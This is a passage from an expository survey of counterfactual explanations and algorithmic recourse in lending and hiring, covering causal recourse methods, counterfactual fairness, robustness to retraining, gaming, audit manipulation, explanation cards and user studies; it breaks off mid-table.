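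An example from Plečko and colleagues can be restated in terms of a training course with a pass mark of 1. Without the course, scores are spread symmetrically around 0, and with it, they have the same spread around 1. A woman who hasn't taken the course scores 0.5. If people who score above average without the course score equally far above average with it, she would have scored 1.5 and passed. But if the course suits people who were struggling, and those half a point above average without it end up half a point below average with it, she would have scored 0.5 again. A randomised trial can't distinguish these possibilities, because each participant either takes the course or doesn't, and each group's scores would have the same distribution in both cases.

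Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed two ways to give advice that will probably work when only the causal graph is known, meaning which variables affect which but not by how much. The first assumes that each variable is some unknown function of its causes plus random noise with a normal distribution. It uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible functions, to average over all the functions that fit the data reasonably well. This gives a range of outcomes for each action. The method recommends an action only if

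average output − γ × standard deviation of the output ≥ 0.5,

where 0.5 is the approval threshold and γ sets the safety margin. The less certain the effects of an action are, the further past the threshold it has to aim.

The second method drops the assumption about noise. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who resemble the applicant in everything the action doesn't affect. The advice then suits that group on average, but any one person in it may respond differently.

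They tested both on simulated loan applications with seven variables. Because they had written the true equations, they could check whether the advice worked. The table shows the results for a linear model of the decision.

| How the researchers predicted the effects | Advice that worked | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Linear fit to the data | 19% | 15.4 |
| Flexible curve fitted to the data | 41% | 15.6 |
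| Gaussian process with a safety margin | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 93–94% | 21.7–23.7 |

Advice from the linear fit required almost the same effort as advice from the true equations, but it failed four times out of five. This is probably because the least demanding advice is always calculated to bring a person exactly to the decision boundary, so even a slight overestimate of its effect leaves them just short. Advice from the Gaussian process avoided this by requiring about 14% more effort than necessary. The contrast was much smaller for other models of the decision, with advice from the linear fit working in 80% of cases for a neural network and 94% for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

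Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues left ordinary counterfactual advice out of the experiment because they couldn't tell how to score it. Such advice doesn't specify whether the effects of a change should be allowed to follow, or how much effort it would take to prevent them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ignoring causes would have done better or worse than the linear fit.

A what-if based on an intervention keeps a person's background conditions the same, but someone who acts on it applies again later, when some of those conditions may have changed. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam and is told to attend office hours before retaking it. Her score depends on attendance, ability, stress and sleep. She scored 0, the pass mark is 1, and attending adds exactly 1, so she would be certain to pass if everything else stayed the same. If her ability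 stays the same but her stress and sleep are redrawn at random, her chance of passing is 50%. The same equations give her a chance of about 29% even if she ignores the advice.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggested using their method that makes predictions for the individual if the background conditions mostly describe the person, and their method based on group averages if the conditions mostly describe circumstances that may change. Plečko and colleagues let some conditions persist and others change, but their method needs either assumptions about how the two are related or records of people before and after they acted.

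The direction of cause and effect is often uncertain. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) describes a mortgage applicant whose savings and debt are related. The data fit equally well whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The advice that takes the least effort under each theory leads to a refusal under the other. Advice that gives targets for both savings and debt works under either theory, because it no longer matters which affects which, but it takes slightly more effort to follow.

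One method looks for advice that works under every candidate graph, and another accepts advice that works under a chosen share of them. In a simulation with 20 variables and 20 possible graphs, the strict method found advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice actually led to the decision they wanted for 251 of them. The relaxed method, which required success under 80% of the graphs, found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184. Its advice could fail because the true graph could be one of the four under which the method allowed failure.

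All 436 recommendations had passed a repeat of the method's own check, so an adviser without access to the true equations would have had no warning. Li and colleagues recommend listing the graphs under which advice fails alongside the advice itself. Strictness also left 659 people with no advice. In a simulated loan study where people couldn't change their savings directly, the strict method found advice for 20% of applicants when there were four candidate graphs and for 1.9% when there were eight.

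Other recent work still assumes a known causal model. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies what happens when many people follow a lender's advice and the lender has to adapt its model, but leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future research.

### Had the applicant been a man

People often phrase a complaint about discrimination as a what-if question, such as "Would the lender have approved her if she had been a man?" The lender's formula uses only income, savings and debt. If those stay at 40, 4 and 10, her score is 38 either way.

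But suppose that the income equation given earlier describes women and that men with the same experience earn 10,000 more because employers discriminate. With the same background conditions, she would have earned 50 as a man. Her savings would have been 6, her debt would still have been 10, and her score would have been 50 + 12 − 10 = 52, so the lender would have approved her.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition of fairness on this second reading. Write *A* for the protected attribute, such as sex or race, *X* for the person's other features, *U* for the background conditions and *Ŷ* for the prediction. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features *x* and attribute *a*, every prediction *y* and every other value *a*′,

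*P*(*Ŷ*_{A←a}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = *P*(*Ŷ*_{A←a′}(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*).

The arrow stands for an intervention calculated with Pearl's three steps, so only variables that the attribute doesn't affect stay fixed. By this definition, the lender's formula is unfair to the applicant even though it doesn't use her sex.

The definition is easy to word in a way that suggests the opposite of what it means. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a world in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal", although the formula it then gives is correct. A reader who followed the description instead of the formula would hold income at 40 and find the lender fair.

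Kusner and colleagues show that a model can satisfy the definition by using only information that the attribute doesn't affect, including background conditions inferred from the data. They tried this on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex had affected all of these results. One of their fair models used an estimate of each student's underlying knowledge, and the other used the part of each result that race and sex didn't explain. The fair models were less accurate, with typical errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that only left out race and sex.

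The definition has the same problem of unknown equations. Kusner and colleagues write that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are in general impossible to falsify, even with experiments on every variable, and they recommend treating such models as provisional. Silva, a coauthor, returned to this point in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, which anyone can check from data. A lender could achieve it by measuring each applicant against the average and spread for their own sex. But a woman who ranks high among women might have ranked low among men had she been a man. Whether she would have depends on how a person's position in one group carries over to the other, and nobody is observed in both.

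Silva takes another criticism more seriously. A fair lender in the example could score the applicant as if she earned 50, but she would have to repay the loan from an income of 40. Silva's own example is a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against him. Treating him as if he faced no prejudice doesn't reduce the risk that he will default. Silva argues that the owner shouldn't carry the whole risk of an unfair society, and that public funds or tax incentives for banks could share it. This is a political proposal, and a better causal model wouldn't settle it.

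### Can anyone change only her sex or race?

The income equation treats sex as a cause and lower pay as its separate effect. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, Lily Hu, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart have objected to this way of thinking because sex and race are social categories that nobody can switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. If being a woman in a particular society partly consists in how employers, banks and relatives treat her, then lower pay is part of what the category means rather than a separate effect of her sex, and "the same applicant, but a man" doesn't describe a definite person.

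Someone who rejects that argument still has to decide how far back the change goes. If the applicant had been a man from birth, she might have chosen another occupation and had more or fewer than five years of experience. If employers had taken her for a man since her first job, her education would be the same. If the lender alone took her for a man, nothing on her application would change. With race, the question extends to earlier generations. Kusner and colleagues wrote that if a person's race is protected and depends on the mother's race, the mother's race should normally be protected too. Silva has since stressed that their definition doesn't require this and that the choice is a value judgement.

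Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible although no one could carry them all out together. Silva, who argues along the same lines, summarises the objection as saying that race has many aspects and no single intervention obviously controls them all, so no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. Put like that, the conclusion doesn't follow, since an employer's reaction to an applicant's skin colour can be a cause whatever is true of race as a whole. But this version of the objection is easier to answer than the claim that the supposed effects of race are part of the category itself. Silva also repeats another writer's jibe that many statisticians who deny that race is a cause have worked for a testing company with an interest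 in denying it, but that has no bearing on whether they are right.

The shorthand reply works best when someone writes out what it stands for. "Had employers paid her as they pay men" is a definite supposition and gives a score of 52. "Had she been a man" leaves open what else changes, and different lists of changes can lead to different decisions. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models on the ground that they make the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness explicit. Those assumptions may still be wrong, but making them explicit helps in a dispute, because a critic can point to the arrow from sex to income and say what is wrong with it.

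Some definitions of fairness let an attribute affect a decision through certain routes but not others. If a lender argues that unequal pay is the employers' fault and that it may rely on actual incomes, it wants income held fixed when the query changes an applicant's sex. Its opponents want income to change as well. As de Aguas and Jullum note, fairness queries differ in whether they fix the attribute, vary it while preserving selected facts, or limit the routes through which it can matter. A causal model can answer each of these queries, but it can't determine which one is the right test of discrimination.

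### Swapping the name on an application

Audits that swap names avoid most of this dispute. An auditor sends employers applications that differ only in the name, using some names that readers associate with one ethnic group and some with another, and compares the replies. Kusner and colleagues interpret such an experiment as an intervention on one aspect of race, the reader's perception of it. The auditor doesn't need to know what the applicant's life would have been like, because the applicant is invented and the rest of the application stays the same.

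The auditor still has to consider what the name suggests besides race. If one name also suggests a poorer family or an older person, the reader may be reacting to that. The experiment would still show that the name matters, but not that perceived race was the reason.

Holding the rest of the page fixed also limits what the audit can detect. If discrimination has already lowered an applicant's grades or pay, both versions of the application contain the lower figures. The invented lender would pass this kind of audit because its formula doesn't use names, so both applications in each pair would get the same score. Yet the applicant would have been approved if employers had paid her as they pay men.

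The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to like them. Members of one racial group also like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each driver's liking for red cars equals their aggression, plus 2 for members of the group. Insurer A sets its price from this liking alone. Insurer B first subtracts 2 for members of the group, which leaves only aggression. The table shows the prices for a member of the group whose aggression is 3 and whose liking for red cars is therefore 5.

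| | Actual price | Another race on the form, same liking for red cars | Another race, with the liking for red cars following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Insurer B | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Changing only the race on the form makes no difference at Insurer A but raises the price from 3 to 5 at Insurer B. An auditor who used that test would accuse Insurer B. Under counterfactual fairness, however, Insurer A is the unfair one, because it charges this driver 2 more than it would have if he had belonged to another group and had the same driving habits. A law that forbids insurers to use race would prohibit Insurer B's pricing, and the driver would pay more as a result.

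## Can a person rely on a single counterfactual explanation?

Suppose the lender states every condition and tells the refused applicant, "With savings of 10, and your income and debt as they are, you would have been approved." The statement is valid, but it covers only that exact application, and her new one will probably differ a little by the time she reapplies.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a similar case. A bank rejects an application from a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her balance will then match the advice, but her age and income will have changed. She is assuming that those changes do no harm, that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and perhaps that the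 bank gives people like her similar advice.

Each assumption corresponds to a condition on the model. Let *f* be the score, *t* the approval threshold, *x* her actual application, *x*′ the counterfactual and *z* any other application.

| What she assumes | Name of the condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more than advised also works | Monotonicity | Raising the feature by any amount beyond *x*′ keeps the score at *t* or above |
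| Small changes elsewhere do no harm | Stability of the counterfactual | There are limits on each feature, with *x*′ strictly inside them, such that *f*(*z*) ≥ *t* for every *z* inside |
| Similar applicants get similar advice | Stability around the input | There are limits on each feature, with *x* strictly inside them, such that *f*(*z*) < *t* ≤ *f*(*z* + *x*′ − *x*) for every *z* inside |

The invented lender's formula is monotonic, since extra income or savings never lowers the score. But savings of 10 fail both stability conditions, because they put the applicant exactly on the decision boundary. Savings of 12 pass both and give her a score of 54. The lender would then still approve her with any combination of income above 39, savings above 11.5 and debt below 12. The same 8,000 in extra savings would also work for every applicant with an income between 39 and 43, savings between 3 and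 6 and debt between 9 and 11. Minimality therefore works against stability, because the smallest change that brings approval leaves no margin if any of her figures turns out slightly worse.

A more complex model can break all three assumptions. Suppose another lender uses a decision tree fitted to past loans:

- savings below 9: refusal
- savings from 9 to 14: approval if debt is at most 10.5, otherwise refusal
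- savings above 14: approval if income is at least 45, otherwise refusal

Savings of 10 are again valid for the applicant. If she saves 15 instead, the lender refuses her, because her income is only 40. The lender also refuses her if her debt rises from 10 to 11. A neighbour who differs from her only by a debt of 11 gains nothing by saving another 6,000. A tree can learn rules like these from a handful of old loans, such as those of a few low-paid savers who defaulted.

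Oddly, this tree meets both stability conditions, but the simple formula doesn't. The definitions require only that some limits exist, so a debt limit of 10.5 counts even though it leaves her just $500 of room. The width of the limits is what matters to her. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues give the example of a recommended raise of £5,342.04, an exact amount that no employee can expect to get.

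The condition for similar applicants ensures only that a change that works for one applicant would also work for a similar one. A search might still recommend different changes to the two of them. If two routes to approval are almost equally short, a tiny difference between the applicants can determine which route the search recommends to each. Jiang and colleagues report a proof that methods returning a single counterfactual can't, in general, guarantee similar answers for similar people. The proposed remedy is to return varied sets of counterfactuals, so that similar people's sets at least contain similar answers.

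### What one counterfactual rules out

An applicant who can't count on these conditions might still hope to learn something about nearby cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows when an explanation computed from a finished model provides that information.

They begin with the class of all models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Her own result narrows the class to the models that agree with it, *F*_predict. The explanation narrows it further, to the models for which the explanation would also have been correct, *F*_explain. Now draw a random sample *S* of other applications and list every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. An explanation is informative if the list has some chance of getting shorter:

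Pr(*F*_explain on *S* is strictly smaller than *F*_predict on *S*) > 0.

Whether a person can rely on a single counterfactual explanation depends on whether it is guaranteed to be minimal. A "weak" counterfactual is any input that gets the other decision, and a "strong" one is the closest such input to the original.

Suppose the applicant knows only that the lender's score is a continuous function of her figures, and learns that savings of 10 would bring approval. She wants to know the results of a thousand other applications. A continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so for every possible combination of those results, some continuous function produces it and also approves her with savings of 10. The weak counterfactual therefore excludes no combination and is uninformative. The same argument works for differentiable functions, for decision trees of unlimited depth,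 and for any finite number of weak counterfactuals.

A single counterfactual can reveal more about other cases when the model is limited. A tree with at most *K* levels has at most 2^*K* end points, and fitting the counterfactual can use one up, leaving fewer for other cases. A limit on how fast the score can change also helps if the lender reports the counterfactual's score. At the invented lender, the score changes by at most 2.45 points for each $1,000 of straight-line distance. If the applicant knows this, and knows that savings of 12 would score 54, she can work out that the lender would approve every application within 4 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 1.63 of that one.

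A strong counterfactual is informative however complex the model is, because it rules out approval at any shorter distance. The applicant's closest counterfactual is about 4.9 away in straight-line distance, so the model would refuse every application nearer than that. She can therefore learn which smaller changes would fail, but not how far approval extends around the counterfactual, which she needs to know before she spends two years working towards it.

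The paper's earlier title, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, overstates the theorem, given the exception for strong counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues add that no practical search guarantees the minimum. This fairly describes the usual searches on neural networks, but the solver that Ustun and colleagues used does guarantee the minimum for linear models.

The result is also easy to overinterpret. It counts a model as excluded only if the explanation makes it impossible. An applicant who thinks that banks rarely use wildly irregular models may reasonably conclude that savings of 10.1 would probably work too, but the framework doesn't consider how likely each model is. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments to future research. The definition also ignores the counterfactual itself, since a random sample of continuous values almost never contains that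 exact point. The counterfactual is still enough for an applicant who can match it exactly, provided the model hasn't changed.

An informative explanation isn't necessarily useful. An explanation counts as informative even if it determines the results only in a tiny region, so Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement. They accept that uninformative explanations can roughly guide a developer who is looking for faults, but they object to relying on them in settings such as lending, where people expect to draw safe conclusions about other cases.

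### Retraining can cancel the answer

The lender may also have retrained its model by the time the applicant returns. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often a counterfactual still works after the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for cases with unfavourable predictions, and tested each counterfactual on 200 altered versions of its network. Some versions had the same data but a new random starting point. Others had resampled or additional data, some flipped labels, a different architecture, or small random changes to the weights.

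The table gives results for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit, and for a dataset on breast tumours. Survival is the share of valid counterfactuals that remained valid, averaged over all the altered versions. Distance is the average change per feature, scaled by that feature's median absolute deviation.

| Method | Survival, credit | Distance, credit | Survival, tumours | Distance, tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
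| Wachter and colleagues' search | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| Nearest case on file with the other outcome | 83% | 0.86 | 95% | 1.55 |
| APΔS, built for small weight changes | 95% | 0.36 | 59% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE, tested on 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

Nearly half of the ordinary counterfactuals on the credit data failed, even though no type of alteration changed more than 5% of the predictions on test cases, averaged across the datasets. Counterfactuals fail far more often than ordinary cases because they lie so close to the decision boundary.

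Robust methods search for counterfactuals that remain valid after such shifts. One approach is to plan for the worst change within set limits. Suppose each weight in the invented lender's formula might move by up to 5% against the applicant. In the worst case, with her income and debt unchanged, her score would be 0.95 × 40 + 1.9 × savings − 1.05 × 10, which reaches 50 at savings of 11.84. She would have to save 7,840 instead of 6,000, or 31% more.

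RobX instead samples points around a candidate and requires their scores to be high on average and to vary little. If the candidate fails, RobX moves it towards a past case that passes. BetaRCE trains a set of alternative models and accepts a candidate only if it is likely enough to be valid on models of that kind. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets users adjust the level of caution with one number, the minimum average probability of approval across a group of models.

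More robust counterfactuals are usually farther from the original input, but not always. On the credit data, APΔS found closer counterfactuals than the ordinary search, and far more of them survived changes to the model. On the tumour data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small weight changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random starting point. APΔS guarantees validity, with high probability, only for weight changes up to a size that its user sets. Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated that size from trial updates, and their estimate was about six times larger for the credit data than for the tumour data, which may explain part of the difference. Such a guarantee can hold within its limits and still be nearly useless to someone whose lender retrains the model from scratch.

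Published results for robust methods also deserve some caution. *RecourseBench* (2026), which re-runs such experiments, reproduced 36 of 72 results to within 15% for ROAR, an early method based on worst-case changes. Validity figures mostly matched, but cost figures often didn't.

With all these methods, the applicant bears the risk that the model will change. A lender could instead promise to approve anyone who meets the stated conditions within, say, a year. The lender would then bear the cost of approving applicants its new model would reject, and applicants wouldn't have to save an extra 31% in case the model changed.

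### Improving one's prospects or only one's score

If many people follow the advice in their counterfactual explanations, they change the data on which the lender trains its next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when the advice stops working as a result.

In their main example, a company uses a model to screen applicants for software jobs. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a busy profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected applicant could study for the degree, which would make her a better programmer, or install a tool that posts trivial changes every day, which would make her profile busier without improving her skills. Researchers call studying for the degree improvement, because it changes the outcome the model predicts, and using the tool gaming,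 because it changes only the prediction. Once enough people use the tool, a busy profile stops indicating skill, and the retrained model no longer relies on it, so applicants who did exactly what the company advised are rejected again.

The same could happen with the lender. A refused applicant might borrow 6,000 from a relative for a week, show savings of 10 and return the money after approval. If many people did this, savings would predict repayment less well, and the lender might then cut the weight on savings from 2 to 1 and keep its threshold. Someone who had really saved 10 would score 40 + 10 − 10 = 40, and the lender would refuse her because of what other people had done.

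The kind of causal advice that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera proposed doesn't prevent this, because the easiest way to raise the score may be to game the model. König and colleagues therefore compared it with improvement-focused recourse, which recommends the easiest action that makes the person likely enough to be truly qualified.

König and colleagues tested ordinary counterfactuals, causal advice and improvement-focused advice in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data. In each setting, the model predicted an outcome from one of its causes and one of its effects. After people had acted on the advice, the researchers retrained the model on data, a third of which came from those people. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal advice. The rate didn't fall in any setting among those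 who had followed improvement-focused advice.

The researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the other two methods always recommended gaming. The experiment therefore shows how much damage gaming can do, but it doesn't measure how often real advice leads to gaming. The people were also simulated, and all of them followed the advice.

Even advice to improve can undermine itself. In another example, half of all applicants have a degree, and everyone with a degree has a busy profile. Applicants also have a hidden trait, autonomy, spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be qualified, applicants need autonomy above 0.45 if they have a degree and above 0.55 if they don't. Among those without a degree, all the qualified applicants, and no others, have busy profiles. The company therefore rejects applicants with neither a degree nor a busy profile, all of whom have autonomy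 below 0.55.

Suppose they all get degrees. Only the 18% between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, but on paper the whole group now looks the same as the original graduates, 55% of whom are qualified. If returning applicants make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share among people with a degree and a busy profile falls to 43%. A model that requires at least 50% will reject everyone in that group, including graduates whom the company used to accept.

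König and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the advice changes only causes and the hidden influences meet one of two conditions. Either they are drawn afresh before the person reapplies, as with a patient's mood on the day of an assessment, or they stay the same and enter the causal equations in a regular enough way, for instance by addition. They advise decision-makers to recommend only actions that can improve a person's qualification. Doing so requires knowing what causes the outcome as well as what predicts it, and it may deny a desperate applicant an easier route that would work today.

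### The explainer's choice

Most loan refusals have many valid counterfactuals, and the lender decides which of them the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues argue that this makes the method paternalistic, even though it is meant to respect people's autonomy. Suppose an applicant could qualify with $5,000 more income or with six more months in the same job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she would do better to wait. If she needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job immediately, the income explanation is more useful. The lender has to guess which applies, or intrude on her privacy by asking about her life in enough detail to find out. It also can't see how following the advice would affect other parts of her life. For example, a higher income might get her the loan but make her ineligible for a housing subsidy.

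The lender may also choose the answer that suits its interests. A bank that sells savings accounts, for example, has a reason to mention savings instead of debt. The answer would still be valid, so checking it against the model wouldn't reveal the motive.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a model's owner can also manipulate explanations by shaping the model itself. They imagined an auditor who measures the average distance between refused people and their counterfactuals in each of two groups. If one group has to change much more than the other, the model looks unfair. The auditor's search follows the slope of the model's output, so where it ends can depend on where it starts.

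Slack and colleagues trained models to exploit this. The search found distant counterfactuals for both groups when it started from people's real data. When the favoured group's data was secretly changed by a small amount, the search found much closer counterfactuals for that group. In one case, adding half a year to a man's age was enough.

On data about crime in US communities, the average distance was 35.7 for mainly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model would have passed the audit. With the secret alteration, the distance for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. Across two datasets and four search methods, the alteration cut distances by a factor of roughly 2 to 20. The manipulated models were at most a little over 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

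The auditor's counterfactuals were true, since each one would have changed the decision, but she was wrong to treat the distances as the shortest possible. A guarantee of minimality would have protected her, but it is hard to compute for neural networks. Slack and colleagues found defences that need less computation. When the search began from a randomly shifted starting point, the advantage shrank to a factor of 1.2, although that model was less accurate, at 75% compared with about 81%. Using fewer features or a smaller model helped too. The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues tested it only on neural networks and on searches that follow the slope.

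Applicants could protect themselves against selective explanations by asking for several, but the lender would then reveal more of its model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals to train a copy of a model they could only query. According to *SoK* (2026), an overview of such attacks, a copy made with 1,000 queries agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in an income dataset. The attacker needed to know only how each feature was distributed on its own. Varied sets of counterfactuals made the copies better because they show more of the decision boundary.

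Counterfactuals can also leak borrowers' data. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) reports attacks that use the distance between a person's data and their counterfactual to infer whether their record was in the training data. Such an attack on a lender's model could reveal who its past customers were. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist any explanation that exposes the model, so applicants will probably keep receiving one or two counterfactuals chosen by the lender.

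### Explanation cards

If the lender gives only one counterfactual explanation, it can at least state the explanation's limits. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes that whoever provides a counterfactual should attach a short card listing the conclusions a person can safely draw from it. The lender can work out these conclusions more easily than the applicant because it can examine the decision boundary.

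The main example uses South German Credit, a dataset of loans from the time of the Deutsche Mark. A decision tree refuses a young applicant without savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account with 100 marks in it. According to the card, this works for any amount above 100 marks, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference. Changes to other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, might lead to another refusal. The same advice applies to people under 26.5 who have no checking account and less than 100 marks saved.

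The condition about the checking account is useful because people are unlikely to guess it, and someone who opens a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit. A second card, for a model that predicts income, recommends a master's degree and a 32-hour week, but the result is guaranteed only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's.

These guarantees are easy to derive from a decision tree, because the conditions that lead to the counterfactual's end point are also the limits for each feature. In the invented tree, savings of 10 lead to an end point that covers savings from 9 to 14 and debt of at most 10.5. The applicant's card would list those limits, so she could see that savings of 9 are enough, and would add that her income doesn't matter within them.

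The method finds the people for whom the same advice works by subtracting the recommended change from these limits and keeping the part that lies within the applicant's own refusal region. Subtracting 6 from the savings limits gives savings from 3 to 8, again with a debt of at most 10.5. Every applicant in that range is refused now and would be approved after saving another 6,000.

Such limits also meet the standard of informativeness, even if the model could be any continuous function, because a stated region of stability determines the result for every application in it. A guarantee of monotonicity from the counterfactual alone does not meet the standard, because it covers only a line of applications that differ in one feature, and a random applicant almost never falls exactly on that line.

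The examples use single decision trees, where the limits can be read directly from the tree. A random forest or a neural network has no single end point from which to read them. Jiang and colleagues describe tools that can verify whether a neural network gives the same decision for every input within a given distance of a counterfactual, but exact methods of this kind tend to need much more computation. If the limits are tiny, a card can warn the applicant but can't make the advice safer. Meeting the limits is enough for approval, but not required. At the invented tree lender, an applicant with an income of 45 and savings of 15 falls outside the limits and is still approved.

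Each card also reveals a whole region of the model, so a modest collection of cards could expose most of a small tree. Nobody has tested whether applicants understand the cards or draw fewer wrong conclusions from them, and the proposal leaves this to future work. The guarantees apply only to the model that produced the refusal. The South German Credit card includes advice for "reapplication" but no warning that the bank may have retrained its model by then.

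## Do counterfactual explanations help people?

A counterfactual explanation can be true, minimal and easy to read without helping the applicant. If the lender tells her that savings of 10 would have got her approved, she may be satisfied with the answer, get better at predicting the lender's other decisions, plan a better second application, or notice when the lender has made a mistake. These outcomes don't always go together. For example, she might be satisfied but wrongly assume that savings of 10 would be enough for anyone.

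### Predicting the model's next decision

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested whether explanations helped people predict the verdicts of an invented app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five inputs: units of alcohol, drinking time, body weight, gender, and whether the person had eaten. The 127 participants, recruited online, guessed the app's verdict on 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group also read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group read matching causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then guessed the app's verdict on 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

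| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both rounds | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (8 to 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group beat the control group by 4.6 percentage points, or about two more correct answers in every 40. Its lead over the causal group was not statistically significant. Its satisfaction and trust ratings were well above the causal group's, but not significantly above those of people who received no explanation. The causal explanations may have been rated low because they added little. Participants could already see that John had drunk 4 units, whereas the counterfactual gave them a new number.

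Accuracy was low in every group, which is understandable because each counterfactual held the other four inputs at one drinker's values. The same 3 units that leave John under the limit could put a lighter person over it.

Participants improved between the two rounds only on gender and on whether the person had eaten, which each had two possible values. They didn't improve on weight, units or drinking time, which took 60 different values in the test materials. The pattern was much the same in all three groups, so it suggests that people learn more easily how a simple category affects a decision, not that counterfactuals work better for categories than for quantities.

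Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared the two kinds of explanation again, but without a control group. Some participants used the alcohol app. Others used a fictional app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. Its cases were the same but had technical labels, so that everyday knowledge would not help. In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases.

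Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, with a medium-sized effect (partial eta squared of 0.11), but the counterfactuals didn't make their predictions any more accurate. Accuracy depended more on how familiar the subject was. Participants correctly predicted 66% of the verdicts about alcohol, the familiar subject, and 56% of those about chemicals, the unfamiliar one, when guessing would have given 50%. Loan decisions are probably more like the chemical verdicts, because few people know how a lender weighs savings against debt.

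In both studies, people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations and predicted about equally well with either. In *Imaginative Thought*, Byrne (2026) draws the same conclusion from the wider literature and adds that people predict better with either kind of explanation than with none.

### Making better decisions

People would rarely want to predict what an app will decide about a stranger. In their second experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that each new case described themselves, and to choose whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, the choices of people who had read counterfactuals matched the app's verdicts slightly more often, by about 3.5 percentage points, or roughly half a question out of 16.

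That average combines two opposite effects. The counterfactual group was about 15 points more accurate than the causal group in safe cases, but about 8 points less accurate in unsafe ones. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from an explanation that mentions the bad outcome. When someone is under the limit, the counterfactual explanation mentions being over it ("he would have been over the limit if..."), and when someone is over the limit, the causal explanation does. A less favorable possibility is that reading counterfactuals made people more willing to drive or handle the chemical in general, which would also raise their accuracy in safe cases and lower it in unsafe ones.

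Neither account is encouraging for refused applicants. A refusal is a bad outcome, and for bad outcomes the causal explanations worked better.

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) comes closest to testing what a refused applicant has to do. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whom a model had turned down for internships. Each student had a rating of 0 to 5 stars in four skills, and each course would add one star to one skill. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters. The plan had to get the student accepted as soon as possible, because the student was struggling to pay rent. The model did not take the rent or the course timetable into account.

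In the first experiment, 100 people used two kinds of explanation. A counterfactual showed the nearest résumé that the model would have accepted, and "reason codes" ranked the three skills that mattered most. For some students, the timetable allowed the counsellor to follow the counterfactual in two semesters. For others it took three, although a different plan would have taken two.

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
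|---|---|---|
| Plans that got the student accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
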